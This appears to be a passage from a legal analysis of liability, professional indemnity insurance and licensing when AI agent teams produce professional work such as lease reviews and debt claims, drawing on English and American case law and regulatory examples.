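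A firm that read a sample of 40 leases by hand and missed the break clause would probably not be negligent merely because agents could have read all 400. The retailer would need experts to testify that competent firms routinely used such tools for this kind of job at the time. It would also have to show that a tool would have found the clause on page 61, which the extractor in this example missed.

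### Causation and loss

Even if the firm was careless, the retailer must show that it would have avoided the loss "but for" the carelessness. Civil courts in both countries ask whether this is more likely than not.

Whether the claim succeeds can depend on which precaution the firm should have taken. Suppose the firm checked 20 leases at random, and the judge decides that a competent firm would have checked 60. A random sample of 60 would have included the retailer's largest shop only 15 per cent of the time, so the firm's carelessness probably made no difference and the claim fails. If the judge decides that a competent firm would have read the ten leases with the highest rents, the claim can succeed, because the largest shop had the highest rent. The retailer's lawyers should therefore argue that the firm chose its sample badly, not just that the sample was too small.

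The retailer also has to prove what it would have done with correct advice. Board minutes about closing the shop would help. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), the English Court of Appeal held that a client must show that it would probably have acted differently, but need only show a real chance that a third party would have cooperated. If the firm's mistake had cost the retailer a 40 per cent chance of negotiating an exit with the landlord, the retailer could recover 40 per cent of the loss.

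Missing records make all this harder to prove, and the memo is more than four years old by the time the retailer discovers the clause. The taskforce suggests that judges can draw inferences in the claimant's favour if the defendant's failure to keep information contributed to the uncertainty. A firm that has deleted its traces may therefore be worse off than one whose traces show an ordinary mistake. Experts could also run simulations with different inputs or safeguards.

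Several breaches, such as a vendor's faulty document reader and a firm's weak check, may combine to cause a loss. The "but for" test works badly if no single breach was necessary or sufficient. The final statement accepts that a court could ask instead whether each breach "materially contributed" to the damage, as English courts already do in some cases of industrial disease and clinical negligence. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords went further and accepted proof that a defendant had materially increased the risk of harm, but courts have not applied that rule outside personal injury.

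Damages should put the retailer in the position it would have been in with competent advice. A judge would deduct the rent from any subtenant the retailer could reasonably have found, and would consider what the memo was for. In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021), the UK Supreme Court tied a professional's liability to the purpose of the advice. If the retailer ordered the memo to decide which shops to close, the £2 million loss falls within that purpose. If it wanted only a figure for its accounts, the firm can argue that it never accepted the risk of a property decision.

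The building society in that case recovered only half its loss because it was partly to blame. The taskforce sees no reason why this defence, called contributory negligence, can't apply to AI. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce's examples include a user who ignores warnings or fails to step in when errors first emerge. A retailer might lose part of its damages if its property manager had a copy of the lease and noticed that the memo looked wrong.

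### Claims over AI-assisted work

Public examples of clients suing professionals for negligence over AI-assisted work remain hard to find, although invented citations have probably harmed many clients. Fortune (2026) reports that a database lists more than 1,300 cases in which a court or tribunal has commented on AI hallucinations in filings. One of its examples is an Oregon case that the court later dismissed. An American client who sues her lawyer over a lost case generally has to prove that she would have won with a competent lawyer. People whose lawyers relied on invented authorities may struggle to prove this, since some had no real authorities on their side.

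In the best-known lawsuit of 2026, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago in March, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as an unlicensed lawyer for a woman pursuing legal action against the insurer. Nippon Life wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. Unlike a client, Nippon Life never relied on ChatGPT's advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* identifies unauthorised practice as the central question, so the result may reveal little about claims by clients.

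Insurers hear about claims that settle before anyone files a lawsuit. In the insurance broker EPIC's 2026 annual survey, seven of 13 lawyers' insurers reported more AI-related claims than a year earlier (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*). Eileen Garczynski, who wrote the survey, said insurers had worried about AI in earlier years but "weren't actually seeing claims". The 13 insurers together cover more than 80 per cent of the Am Law 200, a ranking of the largest American law firms (Bolivar, *AI claims reach legal malpractice market*).

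This is good evidence that such claims exist, but it gives little indication of how common they are. Seven insurers could each have gone from one claim to two. In 2026, 69 per cent of legal professionals reported using generative AI for work, up from 31 per cent a year before, so claims could rise even if AI-assisted work became no more error-prone. The survey also does not separate agent teams from chatbots.

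### Why the vendor rarely pays much

A firm that has compensated the retailer will want to recover the money from the vendor. The taskforce expects contracts to settle most such disputes, and vendors write most of the contracts. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI: The liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) describes the usual terms. The vendor supplies its software "as is" and disclaims responsibility for accuracy. It excludes lost profits and indirect losses, and caps its remaining liability at the fees the customer paid. It may promise to cover claims that the software infringes someone's copyright, but not claims from the customer's own clients. The customer may also have no right to see the logs.

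If the firm paid the vendor £120,000 in fees and the contract caps liability at that amount, the firm can recover at most 6 per cent of a £2 million loss. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap, but a small firm that buys a standard product usually has to accept the terms.

Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, English judges can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap on liability in a vendor's standard terms. The House of Lords applied a similar test in *George Mitchell v Finney Lock Seeds* (1983). A farmer lost more than £61,000 after paying about £200 for useless cabbage seed, and the seller's terms limited him to a refund. The judges held this limit unfair, partly because the seller could have insured against such losses without raising its prices much. A vendor could insure too, but a professional firm with its own lawyers will seem to need less protection than a farmer.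 The vendor may also have chosen the law of an American state, where courts commonly enforce caps between businesses.

The retailer never signed the vendor's contract, so it could try to sue the vendor in negligence. The claim would then be subject to the rule on pure economic loss, which is financial loss that doesn't result from injury or property damage. English courts seldom allow a negligence claim for such a loss unless the defendant took on responsibility to the claimant. Many American states have a similar "economic loss rule", often with an exception for professionals that helps the retailer against its lawyer or accountant but not necessarily against a software company.

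The taskforce thinks the developer of a narrow application may owe a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely to exist, go unnoticed by the user and cause harm. A company that sells a lease extractor might meet all three conditions, but the taskforce's example is a tool that reads medical scans, where the harm is a physical injury. The taskforce thinks companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models underlying such applications, are unlikely to owe a duty when the harm comes from an unforeseeable or insufficiently tested use.

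Application developers may therefore be liable to customers for faults in a model whose supplier accepts no liability to the developers, a position A&O Shearman calls the "squeezed middle". Professional firms are in a similar position. English solicitors can't cap their liability to a client below the level of their compulsory insurance, and American lawyers generally can't limit malpractice liability in advance unless the client has independent legal advice. A firm may therefore owe the client the whole loss but recover only a year's fees from the vendor. English law lets a defendant claim a contribution from anyone else liable for the same damage, but this helps the firm only if the vendor was itself liable to the retailer.

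Proof becomes harder still if several companies supplied the agents. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, imagines an agent from one company that hands work to a second company's agent, which calls on a third company's. She argues that American product law's doctrine for manufacturers of component parts assumes somebody chose the parts in advance, whereas an orchestrator may choose other agents while the job is running. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it doesn't determine how the three companies should divide the loss.

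Srinivasan suggests mandatory logs and agent identities, and also that the law could presume the orchestrator's developer primarily responsible unless the developer proves otherwise. This presumption would give claimants an obvious defendant, but it would be harsh on the developer when a firm had connected the orchestrator to a poor extractor. Better logs would help under whichever rule a legislature chose, but they would not raise the firm's £120,000 cap.

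### Product liability

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems that run over the internet. To make claims easier to prove, it lets a court order a company to disclose evidence. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) presents the directive as an example of a different regulatory philosophy from that of the taskforce's statement.

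None of this would help the retailer. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. The directive excludes property and data that the owner uses only for professional purposes. A family that lost its savings through bad advice from an agent team would have no claim either, because the loss would be purely financial. The EU proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but later dropped it.

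Under the new rules, if a walkway collapsed because of a defect in the software that designed it, an injured visitor could claim against the software's manufacturer. A liability cap in the manufacturer's contract with the engineering firm would not limit the visitor's claim. The visitor would still have to show that the software was defective, and the manufacturer would probably argue that the engineer should have caught the error.

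Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 is narrower. Whittaker reports that the taskforce thinks the Act currently covers AI only inside physical products such as robots, and that pure software is unlikely to count as "goods". The Law Commission, which advises on reform, plans to review this. Freshfields quotes the statement as concluding that, without strict liability or fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

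### When everyone was careful

That conclusion is hard on a client when nobody did anything wrong. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care with AI agents can't eliminate the risk to others. Suppose a firm tests its extractor on thousands of leases, has people read the most valuable ones, and checks a sensible sample of the rest. If the extractor still misses one valuable clause in 1,000, a firm that reviews 40,000 leases a year can expect about 40 misses. The firm knows this in advance and keeps the savings from using agents, while a few unlucky clients bear the losses.

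Several writers defend the existing law. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) argues that tort law has always had to balance consumer safety against support for new industries and can do so again. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that AI makes imperfect decisions just as people do, and calls the assumption that it is uniquely disruptive "technological exceptionalism". Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of negligence liability for companies that develop foundation models, though mainly with physical injuries in mind.

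Clients of human professionals have always borne the cost of mistakes that a careful person could make, so they might be better off overall if agents make fewer mistakes. But clients could also bear a larger share of the loss, because a firm is vicariously liable for its employees' carelessness, and an agent can make a mistake without any person being at fault. Suppose trainees miss two clauses in every 1,000 leases, and courts treat every miss as careless. The firm pays for both. If agents miss only one clause in every 1,000 leases, but no person is at fault in half of those cases, clients bear the cost of one miss in every 2,000 leases, where before they bore none.

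A contract can solve this problem without a new law. Hughes-Williams and Brain point out that the parties may agree on a particular result, such as an accuracy threshold. A firm could guarantee that its list of break clauses was complete. With one miss in 1,000 leases and an average loss of £50,000 per miss, the guarantee would cost about £50 a lease, or £20,000 for the whole job. A large retailer could decide whether it was worth the price. A house buyer who needs one lease checked has much less power to bargain, so the case for legislation to protect her is stronger. The firm would also have to check its insurance, because many policies exclude promises that go beyond the ordinary duty of care.

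### Whether the insurance responds

Professional indemnity insurance normally covers a firm's civil liability for negligent work. An interviewee in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms* said that most law firms' policies contain no express exclusion for AI, and that underwriters were indicating they would cover claims involving AI "when firms use AI appropriately". Firms buy this insurance to cover negligence, so a policy that covered only appropriate use of AI would be worth very little to them.

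Some insurers have started to write exclusions for AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted one for several kinds of liability policy, including errors and omissions. It would remove cover for claims arising from any use of AI. A firm whose agents do most of its document review could lose most of its cover. The exclusion would also lead to disputes about small uses of AI, such as a spelling checker.

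A new AI exclusion can remove cover for work a firm has already done, because these policies usually cover claims that clients make during the policy year, whenever the mistake happened. If a firm signs the lease memo in 2026 and its insurer adds an AI exclusion in 2029, the firm may have no cover when the retailer sues in 2031. Solicitors in England have better protection because their regulator's minimum terms for compulsory cover allow only listed exclusions, and AI is not on the list. An insurer could still exclude AI from any cover that a firm buys above the compulsory amount.

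Policies outside that scheme often cover only "professional services", and an insurer might argue that an unsupervised agent's work doesn't qualify. A court could approach that argument as Nebraska's Supreme Court did in *Marx v. Hartford Accident & Indemnity* (1968), where somebody in a doctor's office had poured benzine instead of water into a steriliser and started a fire. The court held that whether an act is a professional service depends on the nature of the act, not the title of the person who performs it, so filling the steriliser didn't count. By that test, reading a lease to advise a client on its rights is a professional service even if an agent does it.

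The same decision defined professional work by its use of specialised, mainly intellectual skill, so an insurer could reply that no person used such skill if nobody looked at the leases. This argument is weaker if a professional signed the memo, since the retailer can accuse her of supervising badly, which is a failure in her own service. It is stronger if the firm sold the lease review as a subscription and no professional took part. A firm with such a product may also need technology insurance, and should ask its insurer to confirm in writing what is covered before a claim arises.

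A flaw in a shared tool could also produce many claims at once. Suppose 30 clients each lose £2 million because of the same extractor, and the policy pays up to £5 million per claim. The policy could cover all £60 million if the claims count separately, unless it has an annual limit, but it pays only £5 million if they count as one. In *AIG Europe v Woodman* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that the minimum terms for solicitors' insurance combine claims from similar mistakes only if the underlying transactions are connected. Thirty clients with unrelated transactions would probably have separate claims under that wording, but other policies define related claims more broadly.

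Insurers in every profession are paying attention to this. Most insurers in EPIC Insurance Brokers' survey planned to raise their rates in 2026, and EPIC emphasises rising defence costs. NSPE reports that engineers' insurers say firms are still experimenting with AI, mainly for drafting, research and preliminary analysis. Law360's *Architects Face Liability Risks Over AI Design Reliance* reports that architects' use of AI is changing how insurers judge their risk.

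### Who pays for the £2 million

The table applies these rules to the missed break clause. The firm's policy has a limit of £5 million and an excess of £50,000, which is the part of a claim the firm must pay itself. The vendor pays its full cap of £120,000 unless the table gives a different figure, and this money goes first to reimbursing the insurer. The table excludes legal costs.

| What happened | Vendor pays | Insurer pays | Firm pays | Retailer bears |
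|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm was negligent and the insurance responds | £120,000 | £1,830,000 | £50,000 | £0 |
| The same, but the contract excludes the vendor's liability entirely | £0 | £1,950,000 | £50,000 | £0 |
| The insurance responds, but the retailer was 25 per cent to blame | £120,000 | £1,330,000 | £50,000 | £500,000 |
| The policy excludes AI, and the firm can afford to pay | £120,000 | £0 | £1,880,000 | £0 |
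| The policy excludes AI, and the firm has only £300,000 | £120,000 | £0 | £300,000 | £1,580,000 |
| Nobody was negligent | £0 | £0 | £0 | £2,000,000 |

When the insurance pays, the vendor's cap makes no difference to the retailer and mostly affects the insurer. If the policy excludes AI work, the retailer depends on the firm's own money. The fifth row is optimistic because it assumes an insolvent firm has no other creditors to share the £420,000.

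Judgments against professionals often go unpaid even when no agents are involved. In November 2026, Ohio's Supreme Court suspended a lawyer for citing invented cases and for other misconduct, and Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she owes more than $647,000 in judgments. Most American states don't require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance. A client who plans to rely on an agent team's work should therefore ask, before the job starts, how much cover the firm has and whether the policy excludes AI. The client should ask again each time the policy renews, for as long as it relies on the work.

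## Licensing and work reserved to professionals

Compulsory insurance protects only the clients of firms that need a licence. In England, a software company without a licence could sell the retailer the lease memo, because the law does not reserve legal advice to lawyers. The company would still owe reasonable care and skill, but no regulator could strike it off and no professional rule would require it to buy insurance.

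### Which acts the law reserves

The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities in England and Wales: appearing in court, conducting litigation, preparing certain documents such as property transfers, probate work, notarial work and administering oaths. In the New Law Journal, Nelson quotes the legal scholar Stephen Mayson, who called these categories "historical anachronisms" that did not come from any assessment of risk. The lease memo supports his point, since anyone may write it even though a mistake could cost £2 million.

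Other professions and countries draw the line in different places:

| Work | Reserved to licence holders | Usually open to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Law, England | The six activities | Most legal advice |
| Law, United States | Court work and, in most states, advice on a particular client's situation | General legal information and blank forms |
| Audit, both countries | Audit opinions that company or securities law requires | Bookkeeping and most tax returns |
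| Engineering, US states | Design work that affects public safety | Much product design inside manufacturing companies |
| Engineering, England | Very little | Most design, subject to the building safety duties |

Regulators license individuals because individuals have the knowledge and judgment the work requires, and because a person who could lose her livelihood has a reason to be careful. But an individual can rarely pay a £2 million claim, and she might not choose the software or set the timetable. Regulators therefore license many firms too. A British company usually appoints a firm as its auditor, and a named individual signs the report on the firm's behalf. Many American states license engineering firms on condition that a licensed engineer has responsible charge of the work.

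Language models have been able to pass American bar exams since 2023. Passing the exam shows knowledge, but licensing also lets the regulator penalize a professional by revoking the licence.

### Mazur and the limits of delegation

In 2026, English judges decided how much of a reserved act an unlicensed worker may do. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys had sued Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart for unpaid fees, and they objected that Mr Middleton, who was handling the claim, was not authorised to conduct litigation. In September 2025 a High Court judge held that an unauthorised employee could support a solicitor conducting litigation, but could not conduct it himself, even under her supervision. If that was right, many firms had been allowing staff to commit a criminal offence.

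On 31 March 2026, the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in *CILEX and others v Mazur and others*. The offence is to "carry on the conduct of litigation" without authority. The judges took "conduct of litigation" to mean the tasks, and "carry on" to mean directing, controlling and being responsible for them. An unauthorised person may therefore do any of the tasks on a solicitor's behalf, as long as the solicitor keeps responsibility and makes proper arrangements for supervision.

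The Law Society, which represents solicitors, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) argued that a solicitor must normally approve the documents before anyone starts a case. They accepted an exception for simple claims, such as routine debts, under rigorous controls. The Court of Appeal held that the Act does not require so much prior approval. Some work needs approval in advance, but regular meetings and sample checks may be enough for routine work.

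Lady Justice Andrews stressed that a worker who is not really acting for the solicitor commits an offence, regardless of whose name is on the papers.

The judges declined to list every task that counts as conducting litigation. Issuing a claim and formally serving documents count, but giving legal advice, gathering evidence, writing to the other side and instructing experts probably don't. A team of agents could therefore prepare most of a case without doing any reserved work, although earlier judges have disagreed about whether preparing a witness statement counts.

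### Whether Mazur applies to software

The case concerned a human employee, and there are two ways to apply it to agents.

On one view, agents are the easier case because software can't commit the offence of doing reserved work without authorisation. Ian Jeffery, the Law Society's chief executive, welcomed the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's position that AI has no legal personality, according to Today's Conveyancer's *New Law Society guide informs solicitors AI risks*. On this view, a solicitor who files a claim with an agent's help files it herself, and it would be odd to forbid a program from doing work that a clerk may do.

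The other view starts from the premise that delegation was acceptable because somebody could manage and control the worker. The SRA had placed conditions on Mr Middleton's employment, so it had some control over him even though he had no licence. It has no such control over an agent, though it could restrict how a firm uses one. A monthly meeting also works differently with a clerk than with an agent, because the clerk may mention that a batch of invoices looked strange.

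The first view is probably right about who may do the tasks, but the second is a better guide to how much supervision the tasks need. Suppose a firm's agents issue 10,000 debt claims a month and a solicitor checks 60 at random. As with the sample of 60 leases, even if the solicitor finds no errors, the error rate could be as high as 5 per cent, so up to 500 people could be sued by mistake every month. A clerk could not issue enough claims between supervision meetings to make that many mistakes.

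Lady Justice Andrews's test matters most when the vendor runs the whole case. If its agents decide whom to sue and when to settle, and a solicitor lends her name for a fee, nobody is conducting the litigation on her behalf. The vendor would probably be the offender, because a company is a legal person and its software isn't.

People who represent themselves may conduct their own litigation but can't delegate it to someone unauthorised. The Court of Appeal accepted that unauthorised people may do purely mechanical tasks for them, as a postal worker does when delivering a claim form. A program that fills in the form and leaves the user to check and send it is fairly close to doing a mechanical task. A vendor whose orchestrator picks the defendant, drafts the claim and serves it has arguably taken responsibility for the case, and would then need a licence.

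### Unauthorised practice in the United States

American lawyers may also delegate to staff they supervise. The larger difference is what counts as legal work. Most states forbid an unlicensed person to advise someone on their particular legal situation, so the lease memo's advice on whether the retailer can leave a shop would probably need a lawyer, though a table of rents alone probably would not.

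Courts have struggled to apply these rules to software. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in legal forms, amounted to practising law without a licence. The state legislature quickly exempted software that carries a clear warning that it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeal court set the ruling aside. Such a warning makes sense for a program that fills in forms, but it means less when an agent has read the user's documents, chosen her arguments and drafted her motion.

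In *Lola v. Skadden* (2015), a lawyer who reviewed documents for a large firm claimed overtime, which the firm said it didn't owe because he was practising law. A federal appeal court reasoned that a person whose tasks a machine could do entirely is not practising law. That was sensible for sorting documents by keyword, but taken literally today, it would mean that fewer tasks counted as practising law each time a better model came out.

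The New York State Bar Association devotes guideline 10A, "Unauthorized Practice of Law and Public-Facing AI Systems", to the problem. The association's guidelines advise lawyers, so 10A is relevant to a law firm that puts a chatbot on its website, but it can't bind a software company that employs no lawyers. Such a company is still subject to the state's statutes, which forbid most corporations to practise law.

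Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI, over ChatGPT's help for a woman in dispute with the insurer, raises the issue most directly. To succeed, Nippon Life would have to get past at least two obstacles:

- **Who did the legal work.** OpenAI can argue that the woman was entitled to represent herself and that she decided what to file. Nippon Life can reply that the text dealt with her own dispute, unlike a book or a blank form. OpenAI's usage policies themselves rule out tailored legal advice unless a licensed professional is involved.
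- **Who may complain.** In 2023 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a law firm's unauthorised-practice claim against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", because the firm had not shown that it suffered any harm. Nippon Life is better placed because it had to pay lawyers to answer the woman's filings.

Published reports of the suit set out allegations, not findings, so it offers no precedent yet.

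### Garfield.Law and other direct sellers

Garfield.Law is the clearest example of a licensed business that sells AI-produced legal work. It helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, and other law firms can offer the service under their own names. Users can calculate what they are owed, send a formal demand, issue a claim and ask for judgment if the debtor doesn't respond, according to Legal IT Insider's *UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law*.

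Before approving the firm, the SRA examined how the firm would check the quality of its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system cannot propose case law, which prevents the invented citations that have embarrassed lawyers, and it takes each step only with the client's approval. The firm promised closer supervision in the period after launch. Named solicitors are responsible for every output and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry the minimum insurance.

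Most of these safeguards reflect how the service worked when the regulator examined it. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* shows that Garfield received its licence on 14 March 2025, on general terms with none specific to AI. The licence also covers probate and appearing in court, well beyond small debts. If Garfield changed its model or let the system cite cases, the regulator would have to rely on its general rules.

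The register lists Philip Young, a solicitor who co-founded Garfield, as head of both legal practice and finance. He is accountable for a system he helped create, which is a better arrangement than most signing professionals have. It would be harder to copy in a large firm, where the people who sign usually didn't build the system.

By October 2026 the SRA had authorised a second technology-only firm. Its founder called other law firms' use of generative AI a "systemic risk", according to Legal Futures' *Generative AI a “systemic risk” to legal sector* (2026). He has a commercial reason to say so, but a model used by many firms could repeat the same mistake at all of them.

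Unlicensed businesses are competing for the same customers. In December 2026 the British government promoted four companies as examples of how AI can improve access to justice, three of which were unregulated (Rose, 2026, *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI*). Their customers can still use consumer law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission used it in 2025 to make DoNotPay pay $193,000 and stop claiming, without evidence, that its service performed like a human lawyer. The FTC's action penalised the advertising but did not bar anyone from the business.

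Arizona is one of two American states that have changed their licensing rules. Since 2021 it has let people who are not lawyers own law firms. KPMG opened a law firm there in 2025, and so did Eudia, a company that sells AI to corporate legal departments. Arizona did not change who may practise law, so each firm still needs lawyers, including one responsible for compliance.

Utah went further with a pilot scheme, run by its Supreme Court, that can also waive the ban on unlicensed practice. The scheme's categories include software with no lawyer involved. Businesses in the scheme report data on complaints and on harm to customers, such as getting a wrong legal result or paying for a service they didn't need. In 2026, Colorado passed a law on nonlawyers' ownership of law firms, according to the Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2026) for its committee on conduct rules.

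### Four ways to reform licensing

Suppose an extractor that ignores loose amendments has produced 500 faulty lease memos at 50 firms. Each of the following reforms would let the regulator pursue a different party.

The first option is to keep personal sign-off. Its main strength is that each memo needs approval from someone who has something to lose and can refuse to release it. It also requires no new law. But a regulator might have to investigate hundreds of signers without reaching the shared cause. Volume is also a problem. If one solicitor had to approve 50,000 small claims in a working year of 1,600 hours, she would have less than two minutes for each. Either the firm would hire many more solicitors and the price would rise, or her approval would become a formality.

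Licensing the firm, as England and Arizona do, makes the organisation that chose the vendor, set the timetable and kept the savings responsible. A firm can also afford to pay compensation more often than an individual can. The main objection is that a company can treat fines as a business cost, or close and reopen under another name. England partly addresses this by requiring licensed firms to name individuals as heads of legal practice and finance. But the regulator would still have to deal with fifty firms, and might have no power over the vendor.

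A regulator could instead approve a system for defined tasks, such as reading English retail leases with their amendments. One good test might then have prevented all 500 errors, and small firms and consumers would not need to run tests they can't afford. Medicine has a precedent. In January 2026 Utah began letting the company Doctronic use AI to renew certain prescriptions without a doctor approving each one, after doctors had reviewed the first 250 in each class of drug. By the rule of three, even 250 faultless renewals would be consistent with an error rate of up to 1.2 per cent, so the later monitoring matters as much as the initial review.

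The best argument against approving systems is that the evidence goes out of date. A vendor may change the model a month after approval, or a firm may connect the approved extractor to an orchestrator that nobody tested with it. American medical regulators address part of this problem by approving a plan for future changes along with the device. Legal regulators would start with much less evidence. The Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence and justice*, a review of the evidence in England and Wales, found that the justice system is adopting AI faster than anyone can independently evaluate its effects on the public.

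Approval also does not determine who pays when an approved system fails. The Law Society's *The future of agentic AI in legal practice* asks whether firms and regulators might one day negotiate with AI systems that behave more like organisations than tools. Unlike an organisation, an approved system would have no assets or directors unless the law required its vendor to provide them.

The last option is to make a named person responsible for the agent team's design. She would answer for what each agent can see, which tests it passed and where people must step in, much as a principal designer answers for how the parts of a building fit together. This would make her accountable for the decision to let the critic see only the table, which sign-off tends to miss. But no profession yet examines or disciplines designers of agent teams, and the vendor may control much of the design. She could become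 a new moral crumple zone, blamed for failures she couldn't prevent, unless she had the power to stop the system and the vendor had to tell her about changes.

The right choice depends on how many jobs one decision controls. Personal sign-off still works for a single large transaction or a bridge, because a professional has time to study the job. For thousands of similar small jobs, relying on a licensed firm with a named designer would be more honest than requiring a signature from someone who has no time to review each one. Regulators could also approve the system itself once they have reliable test results.

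### Wider access and the loss of someone to discipline

In October 2026 the Law Society published *The future of agentic AI in the justice system*, which predicts that agents could become the "default doorway" to justice by spotting people's legal problems and pursuing them on their behalf. *Agentic AI could become "default doorway" into justice system* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that the researchers reviewed developments in China, the United States, Estonia and the UK, and interviewed 19 people working with legal AI and 11 experts on the justice system. According to the report, the justice system has not yet deployed agentic AI, so the report contains forecasts but no results from such systems.

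The paper describes two possible futures. Many more people might be able to use their legal rights, or technology companies might become gatekeepers who shape what people learn about those rights to suit their own business models. The paper also predicts that it will become harder to say where human accountability begins and ends once decisions come from a chain of people and machines. Licensing would help with the gatekeeping problem only if those companies needed a licence, and in England a company that gives legal advice without conducting litigation doesn't need one.

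Four in ten adults would already consider taking a legal question to AI instead of a solicitor, according to Rose (2026) in *Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor*. One worry, raised in Mondaq's *SRA approves first AI driven law firm*, is a two-tier system in which poorer people get standardised answers and richer people get a lawyer. But many people now get no legal help, and a standardised answer may be an improvement for them.

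A cheaper but less accurate service can help far more people. In an invented example, 1,000 tradespeople are each owed £900. A solicitor would charge £600, so only 100 of them sue, and 90 get their money. An agent service charges £50, so 700 sue and 560 get their money, even though the service wins a smaller share of its cases.

In the same example, if 1 per cent of the solicitors' claims and 3 per cent of the agents' claims are against people who owe nothing, the number wrongly sued rises from one to 21. These people need protection. They never chose the service, and if they miss the letter, the court can enter judgment without anyone examining the evidence, which damages their credit record.

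A good reason to keep court work reserved to professionals, even if advice stays open, is that court work can harm people who never chose the service. Someone buying advice can weigh the price against the risk, provided the seller has to disclose its error rate and carry insurance. A person wrongly sued by an agent team needs a regulator who can find the people running the team and stop them from filing more claims.
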